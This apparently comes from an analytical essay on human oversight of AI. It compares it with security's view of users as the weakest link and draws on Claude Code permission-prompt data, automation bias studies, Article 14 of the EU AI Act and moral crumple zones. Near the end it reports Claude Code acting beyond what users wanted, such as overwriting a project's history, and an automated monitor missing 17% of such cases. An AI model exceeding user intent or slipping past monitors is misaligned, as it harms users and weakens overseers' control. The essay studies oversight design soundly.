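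Lain and colleagues see the filter as part of the design, because it lets a company encourage employees to report anything they are unsure about. Zimmermann and Renaud also want people and machines to complement each other, so the objection applies only to the stronger claim that people can do the job alone. The filter also depended on people, because it examined only the emails that someone had reported, and the 252 campaigns had already got past the company's first filter.

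## Human overseers of AI: whether the same mistake is being made

Researchers and AI companies have found that people often oversee AI systems badly, and some of these findings resemble the old complaints about users and passwords. Noticing overseers' failures does not by itself repeat the mistake security professionals made, which was to blame users, urge them to be more careful or remove them from the process without first asking whether anyone could have done the task.

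### How AI researchers and companies describe overseers

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) surveys the weaknesses of a standard method for training AI models. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Casper and colleagues thought developers could reduce the mistakes people make for lack of time or care, but they considered people's inability to judge difficult work well a more fundamental limit. This version of the weakest-link claim describes a human limitation without blaming anyone for it.

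The AI company Anthropic makes a stronger, comparative claim about users of Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, which can run commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask permission before running many of these commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many users were "clicking through reflexively", and reports that an automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did. The company therefore made the check the default on its individual and team plans. But it doesn't blame users, pointing out that the prompts required dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Logging in, an enabling task, interrupts work in much the same way.

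Companies can also overstate what users are able to do. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before doing anything of consequence. Passi and Singh (2026) quote this in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, as an example of the belief that oversight only requires putting a person in the loop.

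### Impossible tasks, then blame

Some critics think the builders of automated systems are repeating the security profession's mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a supply of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the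 uranium core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error", although managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that mostly drove itself.

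These cases show how blame can fall on the nearest person. Elish chose them to explain her concept, so they can't show how often this happens. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents may end up "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm", but their fieldwork cases concern faulty analyses, not users who took the blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on how overseers see their own role. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. An employer or a court may see the overseer's role differently.

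### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to tell whether an overseer has a fair chance. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only with all of the following:

- **Power to intervene.** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count.
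- **Knowledge.** The person understands enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out. Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. By the same reasoning, it is a mistake to blame an overseer who lacks any of these. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, had the power to run the pumps but lacked the knowledge to run them correctly.

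The conditions come from a philosophical argument, and no experiment has shown that the list is complete. They are still useful because most of them depend on whoever designs the system and the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies them to the overseer's working day and recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy, which help people stay attentive. Its discussion section says that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

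The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these conditions for high-risk systems, including knowledge and the power to intervene. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

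Article 14 does not apply yet. A European Union amendment that took effect in July 2026 set its start date as 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review notes that the original date for hiring and similar uses was 2 August 2026.

The awareness requirement comes closest to repeating the security profession's mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list tiredness, workload, time pressure and the way an interface presents information among the causes of automation bias. Telling overseers about the bias changes none of these causes, yet providers may conclude that a notice in the instructions is enough. Security awareness courses have a poor record, as the hospital phishing experiment suggested.

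Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should instead require measures that make the bias less likely. They also see a mismatch, because Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, while the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases an overseer must check in a day. A separate article requires that organisation to choose competent overseers and support them, but doesn't mention automation bias. Enforcement will also be difficult, because a single wrong decision is rarely enough to prove that bias caused it.

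### Human limits as a design problem

Research on scalable oversight does not fit the critics' charge. Researchers in this field assume that people have limited time and ability, and they look for methods that help people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, a second AI model might point out possible flaws in a long piece of code, so that the person can check specific criticisms instead of searching every line.

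Specialists in human oversight increasingly take the same view. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar whose participants treated workload, training, interfaces and the clarity of an overseer's duties as things to design and test together. Sterz and colleagues describe one method that has worked for certain tasks. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and the joint decisions turn out more accurate than when the person can choose any answer.

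Finding out where people need help takes experiments. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew where the errors were. Each participant checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

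Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, while someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%. Success depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, fewer than the 50% expected from random guessing.

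Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Offering half of the participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth had no meaningful effect, though the bonus was only £0.75.

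Participants scored low on conceptual errors, which suggests that many did not understand the rules. Neither a bonus nor a warning about automation bias would fix that. Beck and colleagues write that "performance can only be as good as what people are actually capable of doing". Their participants were not accountants or climate specialists, so an employer might do better by choosing different reviewers. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better, but the researchers measured this attitude without manipulating it, so it may not be the cause.

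The experiment therefore supports using the design approach to diagnose failures, but it does not show how to fix them. Scalable oversight has a similar limitation in practice, because a company can deploy a system before anyone has found an effective way to help the people overseeing it.

### A person as a cure-all

A third group of critics thinks institutions more often make the opposite mistake of trusting overseers too much. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 passed or proposed laws. The documents covered uses of algorithms such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Green found that the policies rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight required, and that most research suggested they could not. Requiring such oversight therefore gives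 "a false sense of security", lets governments adopt faulty algorithms, and shifts responsibility to junior staff.

Green's view of human ability is about as bleak as that of the security professionals who call people the weakest link, but he concludes that the burden of proof should fall on the institution. He would still allow algorithms with human oversight. A government agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

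The laboratory fieldwork in *The Oversight Fallacy* shows how a check can fail even when experts carry it out. Passi and Singh observed computational biologists testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. An agent produced a tidy file with results within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed, to represent the whole group.

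The scientists caught the error because they had the time and expertise to examine the agent's method. Many users will lack the time or expertise to do this. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking the agents' work would have meant reading 7,230 words.

Neither work shows that overconfidence in overseers is more common than blame. Green counted policies, not accidents or disciplinary cases, and the fieldwork comes from one laboratory. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on oversight more mixed than Green does, because operators have sometimes caught automated errors. The two mistakes can also occur together, because a law that relies on an overseer who cannot do the job also provides someone to blame.

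### What approval rates show

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%. Most prompts are probably harmless and deserve approval, so these high rates aren't necessarily signs of carelessness, and they don't measure how many harmful actions got through.

Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 5 and approve the other 995, giving an approval rate of 99.5%. Real users refuse more than that, and their refusals are compatible with catching every harmful action or none:

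| Approval rate | Total refusals | If users catch all 5 | If users catch none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 70 | 5 harmful, 65 harmless | 70 harmless |
| 97% | 30 | 5 harmful, 25 harmless | 30 harmless |

An approval rate alone proves that people approved harmful actions only if more prompts were harmful than were refused. Measuring how often people approve harmful actions requires knowing which prompts are harmful, so Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

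At these rates, people would on average catch fewer than one of the five harmful actions in the example, and the automated check would catch between four and five. Human reviewers would have added little to the automated check, because they refused only 6 commands that it allowed. Together, the two would have caught 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and many real users were already avoiding the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, a workaround much like swapping passwords with a colleague.

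The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve a long stream of mostly harmless prompts, but it does not show that they cannot oversee agents in other ways. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they give plans more thought, though the rate does not show whether they reject the right ones. Anthropic removed people from a task they were failing at, but it measured the alternative first and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. That decision is more defensible than one based on a 97% approval rate alone.

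### Where the comparison with security weakens

Some of the best security remedies, such as password managers, take a difficult task away from the user. It is harder to take judgement away from an overseer, because judgement is the reason for having one. A better interface could have shown the biologists each step of the fly analysis, but only someone who knew the correct method would have seen the problem. An AI system's output may also mislead the person checking it.

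Automated monitors also make mistakes. The engineering article reports that Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The user can judge that better than any monitor, provided they aren't also asked hundreds of trivial questions.

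Removing people can also leave nobody accountable for a decision. Keeping a nominal overseer does not solve this, because the person who answers for the failure may have had little control over it, as Elish's cases show. Passi and Singh would divide the responsibility. Builders would provide usable records of what an agent did, and the organisations that deploy it would decide in advance who may halt it, inspect those records or demand a rerun. Those people would need the time and training to do so, as a recognised part of their job.
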